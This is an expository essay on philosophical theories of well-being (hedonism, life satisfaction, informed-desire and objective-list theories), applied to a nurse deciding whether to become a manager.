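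But Gilbert reasonably expects other people's reports to be useful, because most people enjoy and dislike much the same things, and people tend to befriend and work with others who resemble them. A nurse who has become a manager is probably a fair guide to how another nurse would find the work. She is also the kind of judge Mill had in mind, since she has tried both jobs. The adviser should look for several such people, including some who left friends behind and some who later gave up the job. An adviser who speaks only to current managers will mostly hear from those who liked the job enough to stay.

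### Lived and remembered feeling

When a former manager says that her years in the post were miserable, she is reporting a memory, and people do not remember feelings by adding up moments. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 seconds more while the experimenters slowly warmed the water to 15°C. This was still painful, but less so for most of them. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

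The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus some more, so a hedonist has to call it worse. Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and how it ended, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Levine and colleagues mention evidence that some of this neglect again comes from how people understand questions, because someone asked to rate a whole experience may think she should give its average. That could explain odd ratings, but it explains less convincingly why people volunteered for the extra 30 seconds.

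An adviser choosing a trial for one of these people could pick the one with less pain or the one the person would remember more kindly. A hedonist can give memories some weight, because remembering is also an experience, and a happy memory can give pleasure for decades. But the hedonist counts that pleasure when it occurs, and doesn't let the memory change the value of the original experience. Nobody is likely to spend years brooding over a hand in cold water, so the hedonist should choose the shorter, less painful trial.

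How a person remembers an experience sometimes matters more than how it feels at the time, because memory affects what they do next. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) describes a trial with 682 patients. For half of them, doctors left the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes so that the examination ended less painfully. These patients remembered the whole examination as less unpleasant and were slightly more likely to come back for another. A few minutes of mild discomfort may be worthwhile if they make a person more willing to have a test that could catch cancer early.

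Suppose Mara would enjoy nearly all of her five years as a manager but leave after a bitter quarrel, and would always say afterwards that the move had been a mistake. A hedonist adviser who foresaw this should still recommend the move, unless the memory would hurt enough to outweigh the good years. Someone who cares how her life looks in retrospect might not be grateful for that advice. Kahneman spent years studying feelings from moment to moment, but in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) he concluded that a theory of well-being must also consider what people want for themselves.

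### Satisfaction with one's life

On a life-satisfaction theory, a person's own judgement of her life as a whole matters more than the sum of her feelings. The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner defended the best-known version in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He held that a person's life goes well for her if she is satisfied with it, provided that her satisfaction meets two conditions:

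- It is informed. It does not rest on a mistake about her life that would change her mind if she discovered it.
- It is autonomous. The standards she judges by are her own, and not the result of indoctrination or manipulation.

If Mara is satisfied as a manager only because she wrongly believes that her staff respect her, her satisfaction fails the first condition. It passes if she would still be satisfied after learning the truth. Sumner trusts what people say about their own lives unless there is reason to think that one of the conditions is not met, so an adviser who follows him can begin by believing Mara. Mara has to forecast how she will judge her life as a whole, since she might be tired and irritable on most days in the new job and still be glad to be living that life.

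In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), the American philosopher Daniel Haybron objects that such verdicts are arbitrary. Mara will feel grateful for her life if she thinks of patients her own age who have died, but she may be disappointed if she thinks of what she hoped for at twenty. Both comparisons are reasonable, and she could switch between them without anything else in her life changing. She might even be satisfied with a life that is going badly for her, because she thinks it wrong to complain.

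A defender of Sumner could answer that most people don't switch standards so freely, and that his second condition already tells the adviser to use the standards Mara has made her own. This works if her standards are settled. If she believes in both gratitude and ambition, the adviser may get different answers on different days, with no reason to prefer any of them. Some philosophers raise a related worry, that people lower their standards because their options are poor, about the high quality of life that many disabled people report.

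Plant has a different objection: babies cannot judge their lives as a whole and many adults seldom do, yet all of them can be well or badly off. One could reply that what counts, at least for adults, is the judgement they would make if they stopped to think. But then their well-being depends on a judgement they have never made. It seems safer for an adviser to treat dissatisfaction as good evidence that something is wrong than to treat satisfaction as proof that all is well.

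### What happiness scales can rank

According to the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), an adviser can hardly ever learn from surveys whether, for example, managers or nurses are happier on average. A typical survey offers the answers "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". These have an order, but nobody knows how far apart they are. Researchers usually number them 1, 2 and 3 and take averages, although other numbers in the same order would fit the answers just as well.

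Suppose that all the nurses in a survey say they are pretty happy, while 60% of the managers say they are very happy and 40% say they are not too happy. On the usual scale, from 1 for "not too happy" to 3 for "very happy", the nurses average 2 and the managers 2.2. But if "pretty happy" should count as 2.5, because it is closer to the top answer than to the bottom one, the nurses average 2.5 and rank above the managers. We can't determine from the survey which scoring is right. Bond and Lang add that people who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are. They re-examined nine well-known results from happiness research and argued that the answers alone do not establish any of them.

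Other economists have tried to make the surveys usable. *Robust ranking of happiness outcomes* (Chen et al., 2022) proposes comparing medians instead of averages. The median person is in the middle when everyone is lined up from least to most happy, and stays there however researchers number the answers. In the invented survey, the median manager is very happy and the median nurse only pretty happy. But the median doesn't show how miserable the other 40% of managers are, which Mara would surely want to know.

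*How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) argues that many reversals would require people to use the scale in an implausibly uneven way. In the invented survey, a little unevenness is enough to reverse the result, because the averages are close and the managers' answers are much more spread out. It takes much more when one group is far happier than the other and their answers are similarly spread. An adviser can therefore pay some attention to large differences and ignore small ones.

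The same problem affects Mara's own sum, which treats a point of enjoyment as equal in size to a point of loneliness. She can check this to some extent by asking herself whether one day at +2 would make up for two days at −1, but her answer may only show which days she would choose, rather than how strong her feelings are.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person whatever experiences she most enjoyed for the rest of her life. She might believe she was writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, and she would not know that she was on the machine. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, because we want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not just have the experience of doing so. If he is right, a hedonist adviser would give bad advice even if she could forecast every feeling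 perfectly, because she would recommend the machine.

Hedonists might first question how much people's reluctance proves. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine they were already on such a machine and could leave it for their real lives. When he told them nothing about what those lives were like, nearly half chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore come from attachment to the life people already have. But attachment to their present lives can't explain why more than half still chose to leave.

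The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends a different answer to the hedonist. She can admit that most of us believe real achievement and friendship are valuable, and say that this belief makes us better off. People who constantly try to maximise their pleasure find it hard to lose themselves in a book or a game, so they enjoy it less. This is called the paradox of hedonism. Someone who thinks that reading or friendship is worthwhile in itself will probably get more pleasure from it. A hedonist adviser could therefore tell Mara to think about whether the work is worth doing and to stop checking whether she is enjoying herself.

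This explains why people might refuse the machine even if hedonism were true. But they would also refuse it if real friendship were good for them in itself, so we can't tell from their refusal which explanation is correct. The difference could matter to Mara. Suppose the adviser learns that the staff in the new hospital, desperate to keep a manager, would pretend to like her for as long as she stayed, and that she would never find out. A hedonist has to count the pleasure of their company in full. If that is a mistake, the adviser can't correct it by forecasting Mara's feelings more accurately.

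## Advice based on what a person wants, or would want if informed

A desire theorist can explain why it matters that the staff only pretend to like Mara. She wants them to like her and they don't, so in that respect her life is going worse than she thinks. On a desire theory, an adviser has to find out what Mara wants and which option would give her more of it. That looks easier than forecasting five years of her feelings, because she has already said she wants the post.

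Economists turned from feelings to preferences partly because preferences are easier to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, especially when comparing different people, whereas people reveal their preferences through their choices. If Mara would take the post for 40% more pay but not for 20%, an economist can infer that the move's drawbacks outweigh its other benefits by the equivalent of a raise somewhere between the two. From enough choices, he can rank her options and give higher numbers to the ones she prefers. Economists call this numbering a utility function, and they can construct it without deciding how far "pretty happy" is from "very happy".

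But we can't infer what a person wants from her choice unless we know what she believed when she made it. If Mara takes the post thinking that her friends will visit every month, her choice doesn't show whether she would take it if she knew they wouldn't. An adviser also has to help before Mara chooses, when there is no choice to observe.

Greaves and Lederman list three faults in the view that well-being is simply getting what one actually prefers. Too many things would count as part of a person's well-being. People regard some of their own preferences as defective. And preferences can be circular, as when someone prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. She can't be better off with each dessert than with the next. If Mara preferred the distant post to staying, staying to a junior post nearby, and the junior post to the distant one, an adviser could not tell from her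 preferences which was best for her.

### How the simple theory breaks down

On the simplest desire theory, what is good for a person depends only on what they want now. In the standard counterexample, an angry adolescent whose mother won't let him go to a nightclub holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. Pulling it would fulfil his strongest present desire, but he would plainly be better off if he put the gun down. Desire theorists therefore usually count a person's desires over their whole life, so Mara's adviser has to consider what Mara will want at fifty. This is harder to know if the move changes what she wants.

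The obvious way to count a person's desires is to give each one a number for its strength, then add the numbers for fulfilled desires and subtract those for unfulfilled ones. Parfit objects to this method with the example of an imaginary drug. Someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose gives you no pleasure, but going without it would soon become very painful. You have a free supply for life. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 9, and your standing wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2. Even if we count that wish afresh every day, the addiction adds 7 a day to your total, or about 2,500 a year. The method therefore implies that the injection benefited you greatly.

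Parfit considers ignoring any desire that you would rather not have, but this fails for pain. Someone in agony strongly wants not to be in that state, and would also rather not have that desire, because if she didn't mind the state it wouldn't hurt. Ignoring her desire would imply that agony is not bad for her. Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the drug, and you took the morning cravings it causes into account when you formed that preference.

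Heathwood doubts that the case makes sense. If you badly want the injection, know that you are getting it and still want it while it happens, it is hard to see how you could not enjoy it, particularly on Parfit's own view that pleasures are experiences we want as we have them. If you do enjoy it, the harmless "addiction" looks much like a taste for morning coffee. Heathwood also asks why a fairly weak wish about one's life as a whole should outweigh much stronger daily desires. Mara's desire for the post is a global preference, or close to one, and her desire to see her friends on a particular evening is a local one. If Heathwood is right, an adviser shouldn't let the global preference decide the advice by itself, because the evenings also count and there will be thousands of them.

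Desires about other people cause a different problem. In another of Parfit's cases, you meet a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and you strongly want him to recover. He does recover, but you never meet him again or hear about it. If well-being were getting whatever one wants, his recovery would have made your life go better. Parfit finds this implausible and suggests counting only desires about one's own life, a view he calls the Success Theory.

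It isn't always clear which desires are about one's own life. Parfit imagines being an exile who can never get news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, this is not bad for him on the Success Theory, even though he wanted the child to live. But if their lives go wrong because of how he brought them up, it is bad for him, since he wanted to be a successful parent. Heathwood replies that a fan's desire for her team to win isn't about her own life, yet winning seems to be a good thing in that life. He says the problem still has no generally accepted solution. Mara's adviser could ask what she wants for her father. On the Success Theory, a desire to be a daughter who is there when he needs her counts toward her own well-being, but a desire for him to have good care does not.

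In the last of these cases, an orphan has trained as a monk since he was very young. He can stay in the monastery or work outside it as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what the other two lives would be like, so he chooses to stay. His preference is global and concerns his own life, and he may never regret it, but he might still have been better off outside. To allow for this, a desire theorist has to ask what the monk would want if he knew what the other lives would be like.

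### Adaptive preferences

The monk lacks information about other ways to live, but he has also come to care about the one life his upbringing offered him. His preference is adaptive, meaning that it was shaped by the narrow range of options he has had. An adaptive preference can persist even after a person learns a good deal about the alternatives.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster argued that people can stop wanting what they can't have without noticing the change, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He distinguished this from deliberately learning to like what one can have. He thought that people who adapt unconsciously tend to disparage what is out of reach, whereas people who train themselves tend to find more good in what they have.

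The economist Amartya Sen argued that desires can be a misleading measure of well-being. A beggar without hope or a housewife dominated by her husband may learn to want very little and to take pleasure in small things, so both could appear to be doing well. Sen also cited a survey in Bengal in 1944, just after the great famine, in which widowers were far more likely than widows to report poor health, although he thought the widows were generally more deprived. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water but didn't think of their conditions as unhealthy until they learned otherwise through a government programme.

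Some desire theorists would accept that it doesn't matter where a desire came from. Heathwood thinks that if a pill made a person want everything in a life that now repels her, and she then got more of what she wanted, she would be better off in that life. Nussbaum instead judges the women's situation by a list of things she thinks every person should be able to do and be, such as living in good health. She can therefore say that they were badly off without first asking what they wanted.

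In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader was more cautious about diagnosing adaptive preferences. A woman who gives her husband the best food may know that she is hungry and want to eat more, but also know that she depends on him and can't risk a quarrel. In that case she has made a bargain, and she needs a better bargaining position rather than different preferences. Khader would call a preference inappropriately adaptive only if it is at odds with a person's basic flourishing, arose under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. She wants development workers to find out whether a preference meets these conditions by talking to the women concerned.

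### Disability and the risk of a false diagnosis

Many people with serious disabilities say that their lives are good, and people without disabilities often don't believe them. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, reports that 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated theirs average or better. This figure deserves less weight, because "average" is a lower standard than "good" and the figure comes from a list that Gill helped the campaign group Not Dead Yet compile to oppose assisted suicide.

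An outsider who concludes that these people have adapted like the fox may be the one who is mistaken. People tend to overestimate how long a bad event will depress their general mood, so an outsider who imagines losing the use of his legs may well be picturing the terrible first months and assuming the rest of his life would be like them. Someone who has been disabled for ten years knows from experience what life is like after those months.

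Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews also fit poorly with the idea that people had simply stopped expecting much. People who called their quality of life good or poor gave similar reasons: whether they had found a balance between body, mind and spirit, and whether their relationships were in order. Nearly half of the more seriously disabled group did not call their lives good, so they were evidently able to give a less favorable answer. But the interviews were done at one time, and they can't show how the same people would have rated their lives without a disability.

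Koch (2000) objected to the label in *The illusion of paradox*, arguing that high ratings are paradoxical only to someone who already assumes that disability makes a life go badly. Elizabeth Barnes makes a fuller argument of this kind in *The Minority Body* (2016) and earlier work. To attribute an adaptive preference to a disabled person who is content, one has to assume that she has settled for something worse. But whether disability is in itself worse is the question at issue, and her testimony is some of the best evidence about it. Barnes adds that if we may dismiss her testimony because she lives under constraints, we could also dismiss what gay people say about being gay in a hostile society.

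This argument is strong against anyone who treats contentment as evidence of harm, since they would conclude that a disabled person's life is bad whether or not she complains. But it doesn't show that contented people are never badly off. Malnutrition makes people weak and ill and kills their children, so there is plenty of evidence that it is bad for them even if they don't mind it. Sen and Nussbaum could point to such evidence. Someone who thinks that a deaf woman has merely learned to put up with deafness also needs evidence that doesn't depend on whether she minds it.

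### Telling an adapted preference from a considered one

Suppose Mara had said for years that she didn't want to be a manager, while working at a hospital that never promoted nurses, and then changed her mind the week she was offered a management post. Elster would suspect her old preference. He thought that if a person wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped her want. By this test, Mara's new wish is more trustworthy than her old indifference, because she is now free to accept the post or refuse it.

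The test is less helpful if Mara turns the post down. She may have good reasons, or the years without a chance may have left her unable to picture herself in charge. An adviser could then listen for the signs Elster describes. "I like being at the bedside" describes something good about the work she has. "Managers are all bullies" sounds more like the fox calling the grapes sour, although it might be true of her hospital. The adviser could also ask whether she has ever seen a manager's work close up, and what she would do if a friend offered to cover the cost of trying it for six months.

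None of these questions is decisive, and an adviser will be tempted to ask them only when she disagrees with what the person wants. For example, Mara may have picked up a wish for higher pay from colleagues who often talk about it, but an adviser who approves of ambition will probably not call that wish an adaptive preference.

It is easier to decide how to act on a suspicion that Mara's preference was adapted than to find out whether the suspicion is correct. An adviser can give her information, introduce her to someone in the job, or help her find a third option. This may change her preference if it was adapted, and otherwise she loses only an afternoon. But an adviser who discounts what Mara says and recommends the opposite could leave her much worse off if the suspicion is wrong.

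### From Sidgwick to Railton

Informed-desire theories try to give a general test that a person's wants must pass to count towards what is good for them. Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of every course of action open to him. He required imagination as well as foresight because someone can know that a job involves night calls without knowing what taking one is like. Parfit points out that Sidgwick went on to reject this account, which people who quote it seldom notice.

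The American philosopher Richard Brandt turned the idea into a test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person confronts a desire with the relevant facts, vividly and repeatedly, and sees whether it lasts. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy and described it as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". It excludes value judgements, such as the view that management is a nobler calling than nursing. Brandt expected the process to weaken desires that depend on false beliefs, on generalising from a few untypical cases, or on deprivation in childhood. If Mara wants the raise so badly because her family was poor, the desire might fade when she vividly and repeatedly reminds herself that she now has enough. If it doesn't fade, Brandt counts it as rational, so an adapted preference can pass his test if it is persistent enough.

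Simply asking what a person would want if she knew everything has a further problem, because knowing everything can remove her need for what would actually help her. crazy88, who co-wrote a post on the forum LessWrong under that pseudonym, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows the time and has no wish to look it up. Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy, the mistake of defining something by what would be true in an imagined situation when that situation itself changes the answer.

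The American philosopher Peter Railton tried to avoid it in his article "Moral Realism" (1986). *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his formula, which works like this:

1. Start with an actual person, A.
2. Give A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her surroundings, and faultless reasoning about means to ends. Call the result A+.
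3. Ask A+ what she would want A to want, or to seek, if she were to be in A's actual condition and circumstances.
4. The answer is what is good for A.

Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels wretched and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard on his stomach. Lonnie-plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. It doesn't matter that Lonnie-plus isn't thirsty himself, because the question is what Lonnie should drink.

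Railton consulted A+ rather than a doctor or a sage because he thought that what is good for a person must be able to engage her. An account of her good without that connection would, he thought, be "intolerably alienating". This is the resonance requirement, the claim that something can be good for a person only if she would care about it, at least under suitable conditions. A+ has A's own motives, only better informed, so her advice ought to meet this requirement.

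Philosophers disagree about whether something benefits a person if she would want it when informed but doesn't actually want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that it doesn't. If I would want something when fully informed but don't want it now, giving it to me now fulfils no desire of mine, so on a proper desire theory it doesn't benefit me. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, disagrees. Someone who has never tried pineapple and has no wish to may love it once she tastes it, and he thinks it would be odd to deny that eating it was good for her. An adviser will usually side with Sobel, since there would be little point in suggesting anything new if the person had to want it already. But his example applies only if the person comes to want what she gets, and eating pineapple she never comes to like doesn't benefit her.

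### What Mara's informed self would tell her

To apply Railton's formula to Mara, we have to invent the facts that her informed self would know. Call her Mara-plus.

| What Mara believes | What Mara-plus knows | Effect on her wish to move |
|---|---|---|
| She will visit her father every other weekend | The rota will allow one visit every six weeks | Weaker |
| She will spend most of her time helping nurses | Two thirds of the work is budgets and staffing | Weaker |
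| She will never be any good with budgets | She will learn within a year and enjoy it | Stronger |
| Her friends will always live nearby | Two of the closest will move away soon anyway | Stronger |

Mara-plus pictures both lives in full, rather than counting the rows, and finds out which one she would prefer Mara to seek. If she has a definite preference, it also settles how much a visit to her father is worth compared with a job well done, a question Kant left unanswered. If she is torn, nothing else in the theory can decide between the two lives.

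Mara-plus may also want Mara to stay for their father's sake, which wouldn't make staying better for Mara. Informed-desire theorists therefore count only the desires Mara-plus has for Mara's own sake, but Sobel admits it has proved difficult to say exactly which desires these are.

Another difficulty is that Mara-plus may know things Mara can't find out. Suppose Mara-plus foresees that the new hospital will close in two years because of a decision that nobody has yet thought of. She would want Mara to avoid the post. But Mara has no evidence that the hospital will close, so it would be unreasonable for her to stop wanting the post. Railton could reply that staying is still better for her, and that a person can reasonably choose what turns out to be worse. This seems right, and it means that good advice can have bad results even when the adviser has made no mistake.

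### Could one mind compare every life?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that the whole approach was unworkable, because one can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can make a person unable to experience another as she otherwise would have. For example, an informed self who had to compare all the first kisses open to her would have had many kisses by the time she reached the last, so it would no longer be like a first one. Sobel has since defended informed-desire theories against other critics, and still thinks they are the most plausible on offer.

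She might avoid this problem by forgetting. On the model that Sobel considers most promising, she lives one life, loses all memory of it, lives the next, and gets every memory back at the end. But remembering a sheltered life after living a hundred others isn't much like living it, so she may be no better able to judge it than we are. Sobel adds that the process might drive her mad. Even without these problems, Mara's informed self at 41 may disagree with her informed self at 60, and we would need some way to choose between their advice.

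Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. Someone who chooses between a life of close attention to others and a life of resolute insensitivity is choosing which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, whereas choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change her tastes. To appreciate each life fully, an adviser would have to become the sort of person who lives it. Rosati doubts that anyone so changeable would still have a character of her own on which to base a preference between the two lives.

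Norlin answers that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know. If it means everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati herself might accept the resulting theory. The LessWrong post instead replaces the single informed self with a parliament of versions of the person who have developed along different paths, and lets them vote and bargain. Nobody then has to remember a hundred lives, but no member has lived all the lives that the parliament is choosing between, so members may misjudge the ones they haven't lived.

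The post was about a proposal for working out what a powerful AI should aim at, but its distinction between defining a person's good and finding out what it is also matters for human advisers. A philosopher who defines a person's good as whatever her informed self would choose needs that self to give a clear answer in every case, while someone who uses the informed self only to find out what is good for her can accept gaps and errors. Rosati's and Sobel's objections seriously weaken the definition, but most of the method still works in a case like Mara's. She has worked in hospitals for years, can already largely understand the two lives she is choosing between, and would not become a different kind of creature in either.

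### Would the informed self care about the actual one?

Even if Mara-plus could exist, Mara might have no reason to listen to her. Rosati argues that an adviser who fully understood Mara's options would need emotional capacities that Mara may lack. In Norlin's example, a person freely points out her friends' failings and doesn't feel their discomfort. Her informed self has to feel it to understand the situation, and so wants her to be kinder. If the actual person has no empathy, this advice may matter as little to her as a chocolate-lover's recommendation does to someone who hates chocolate. Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their informed selves wanted for them. Most of us seem to care when we believe we have missed something, but it's less obvious that we would care about the wishes of someone whose feelings had become quite different from ours.

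Rosati also objects that informed-desire theorists identify a person with the motives she has now, whereas people ask what sort of person to become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Mara is timid and wishes she were bolder, Mara-plus will know about the wish as well as the timidity.

Sobel's last objection is that the informed self might look down on the actual one. Having known near-perfection, she may see an ordinary life as a person might see her own life after severe brain damage, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. That life might be good, but she would be judging it by how far it falls short of her own. Railton's wording makes this less likely, since A+ has to consider what to want if she were in A's position, but she might still be unable to put aside the comparison.

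In practice, her pity would matter less to a choice between two ordinary lives, because both would look poor to her and she would still have to rank them. But it could distort the ranking if one life were closer to her own exalted tastes. Human advisers also let their tastes distort their advice, even though they have never known perfection. A professor may urge Mara to take the post because he finds ward work dull and couldn't bear to be a nurse himself.

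### The grass-counter

The American philosopher John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is to count blades of grass in park squares and trimmed lawns. He supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls based his theory of a person's good on the plan of life the person would choose after careful reflection on the facts, and he accepted that counting grass is good for this man. If the man really enjoys nothing else, a hedonist would have to agree.

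Later versions of the case raise a stronger objection to the theory. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could make great and useful advances in applied mathematics, but he prefers to count blades of grass. More information won't help, because he already has it all. Parfit also describes someone who, knowing all the alternatives, would most like a life in which he secretly causes other people as much pain as he can. On the Success Theory, that life could be best for him.

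One reply is to accept this and say that the grass-counter is odd but not badly off, provided he isn't neurotic. Another is that nobody informed would have such preferences. Parfit thinks the second reply inadequate, because anyone who agrees that grass-counting would be bad for the man if he did prefer it has already given up the theory. Sidgwick had reached more or less the same conclusion. He held that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason, and that we have good reason to want some things and not others.

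The grass-counter's preference is easier to accept if he is absorbed and cheerful than if he counts grimly and wants only to go on counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats disagreement about the case as fundamental. An adviser is unlikely to meet him, but she may meet a gifted nurse who wants to spend her free time on jigsaw puzzles, knows what she is missing, and doesn't want it. The adviser then has to decide whether that informed preference settles what is good for the nurse.

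### Why idealise at all?

*Ideal Decisions* (2005) asks whether something is in my interests because my ideal self would choose it, or whether my ideal self would choose it because it is in my interests. Subjectivists have to say that the choice makes it good for me. The philosopher David Enoch argued in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that they then have no good reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones.

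Enoch compares desires to a watch. We keep a watch's battery charged because there is a correct time and we want the watch to show it. If the correct time were simply whatever the watch showed, charging the battery would be pointless. Similarly, if the post is good for Mara because she wants it, it is unclear why anyone should correct what she wants. Enoch thinks it isn't enough that informed desires give more believable answers, because one can always adjust a theory to produce the answers one already believes. Subjectivists also can't give the natural reason for consulting better-informed people, which is that they are better at detecting what is good.

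Sobel answers with the example of an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we might have her clear her palate between samples and make sure that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. These precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, so that her preference is for the flavour itself. They don't assume that some flavour is best for her whatever she thinks. Likewise, if Mara wants the post because she imagines a day full of nurses asking for her advice, she wants a job that isn't on offer. Once she is informed, any desire she has for the post is for the actual one. Sobel also thinks that someone trying to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose an ideal whose implications are so hard to discover.

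Enoch wasn't satisfied, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's answer seems to explain why a subjectivist should want Mara to know what the job is like. But it gives less support to the rest of Railton's formula, since she can have an accurate impression of the job without unlimited powers of thought or complete knowledge of her own physical constitution. Sobel notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams asked only that a person have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis asked only for accurate imagination. A less demanding ideal is also more useful to an adviser, because she has some chance of approaching it.

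The adviser needn't settle the dispute with Enoch first. She should try to find out what Mara's informed desires would be, whether they make things good for Mara or are only good evidence of what is good for her.

### What a real adviser can use

An adviser can't consult Mara-plus, but she can start from Railton's own account of why people doubt their desires, which *Ideal Decisions* quotes. A person who wants something and wonders whether it is really good for her usually feels that she knows too little about it, about herself or about the world, or that she hasn't thought properly about what she does know. These doubts call for different help. If Mara is unsure what the job is like, she can spend a week with someone who does it. If she is unsure how she copes with being alone, the adviser might ask about the last time she lived far from home. If she has all the facts but hasn't slept since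 the offer came, she may just need another week to think.

The adviser can also ask which beliefs Mara's wish depends on. Mara can say whether she would still want the same thing if she could only see her father every six weeks, and the adviser can then ring the hospital to ask about the rota. The adviser can leave facts that wouldn't change her mind until later.

An adviser who tells Mara "You wouldn't want this if you really understood it" is making a claim about Mara's informed self, and should be able to name what Mara has failed to understand. If Mara hears the fact, takes it in and still wants the post, the adviser has lost most of her grounds for the claim. Some grounds remain, because Brandt was right that some facts take time to sink in. But people also wear each other down by repeating a fact every day until someone gives way, and it can be hard for an observer to tell whether a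 fact is sinking in or the person is just giving way.

The adviser's greatest risk is attributing her own desires to Mara-plus. She can check for this by predicting how Mara will react to new information before sharing it. Suppose she expects Mara to be horrified that two thirds of the job is budgets and staffing, but Mara says it sounds restful. The adviser learns something about Mara, and also that her picture of the informed Mara was partly a picture of herself. After two or three such surprises, she should rely less on that picture and more on what Mara says.

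Mara may visit the hospital, hear about the rota, talk it over with her father and want the post as much as before. Her adviser might still think Mara was giving up friendships worth more than any promotion. On an informed-desire theory, the adviser could defend this view only by finding something Mara had still not understood or imagined. If there was nothing left to find, the adviser would have to say that friendship is good for Mara in a way that doesn't depend on how much Mara wants it.

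## Objective goods and the problem of weighing them

Objective list theorists think friendship is good for Mara even if she doesn't want it, and several have listed other things they think are good for people in the same way. An adviser who uses one of these lists still has to decide how much each item counts, and the lists help very little with that.

### Some actual lists

Three of the best-known lists of objective goods are in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) by the legal philosopher John Finnis, *Well-Being* (1986) by James Griffin, and *Women and Human Development* by Nussbaum.

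- **Finnis:** life (including health), knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness (ordering one's own life sensibly) and religion, in a very broad sense.
- **Griffin:** accomplishment, autonomy and the other basics of a human existence, understanding, enjoyment, and deep personal relations.
- **Nussbaum:** life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of one's senses, imagination and thought, emotions, practical reason, affiliation with others, concern for other species, play, and control over one's environment.

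All three lists include personal relationships, but only Griffin's has a separate entry for enjoyment. The lists also have different purposes. Taylor (2015), in *The markers of wellbeing*, classes Griffin's view as a desire theory that comes with a list, and notes that Nussbaum regards her list as only the core of well-being. Her items are capabilities, things a person is able to do or be. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person fasting has the capability to be well nourished. An adviser using Nussbaum's list would ask whether Mara could still see her friends after the move, and let Mara decide how often to see them.

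Recent lists tend to be shorter. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, gives loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples, and *The Elements of Well-Being* has nearly the same five. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He leaves out knowledge, suggesting that when it seems good for someone, the benefit may really be that she has achieved an intellectual goal or exercised an intellectual virtue. Listing knowledge separately would then count the same benefit twice.

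Fletcher also describes a test in which we imagine two people whose lives contain exactly the same goods, then give one of them something extra. If she now seems better off, that is some evidence that the extra thing belongs on the list, but it is weak because we may be thinking of what the thing leads to. With money, for example, we would probably judge the richer person better off, but only because it is hard to imagine money that never buys anything.

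### Naming goods and explaining them

A list of goods doesn't explain why they are good. Fletcher compares the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, with the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them, which explains what makes them wrong. In Fletcher's view, hedonism is a list with one item, pleasure. Desire theories are explanations. They imply that things are good for Mara because she wants them, so one has to find out what she wants to know what is good for her.

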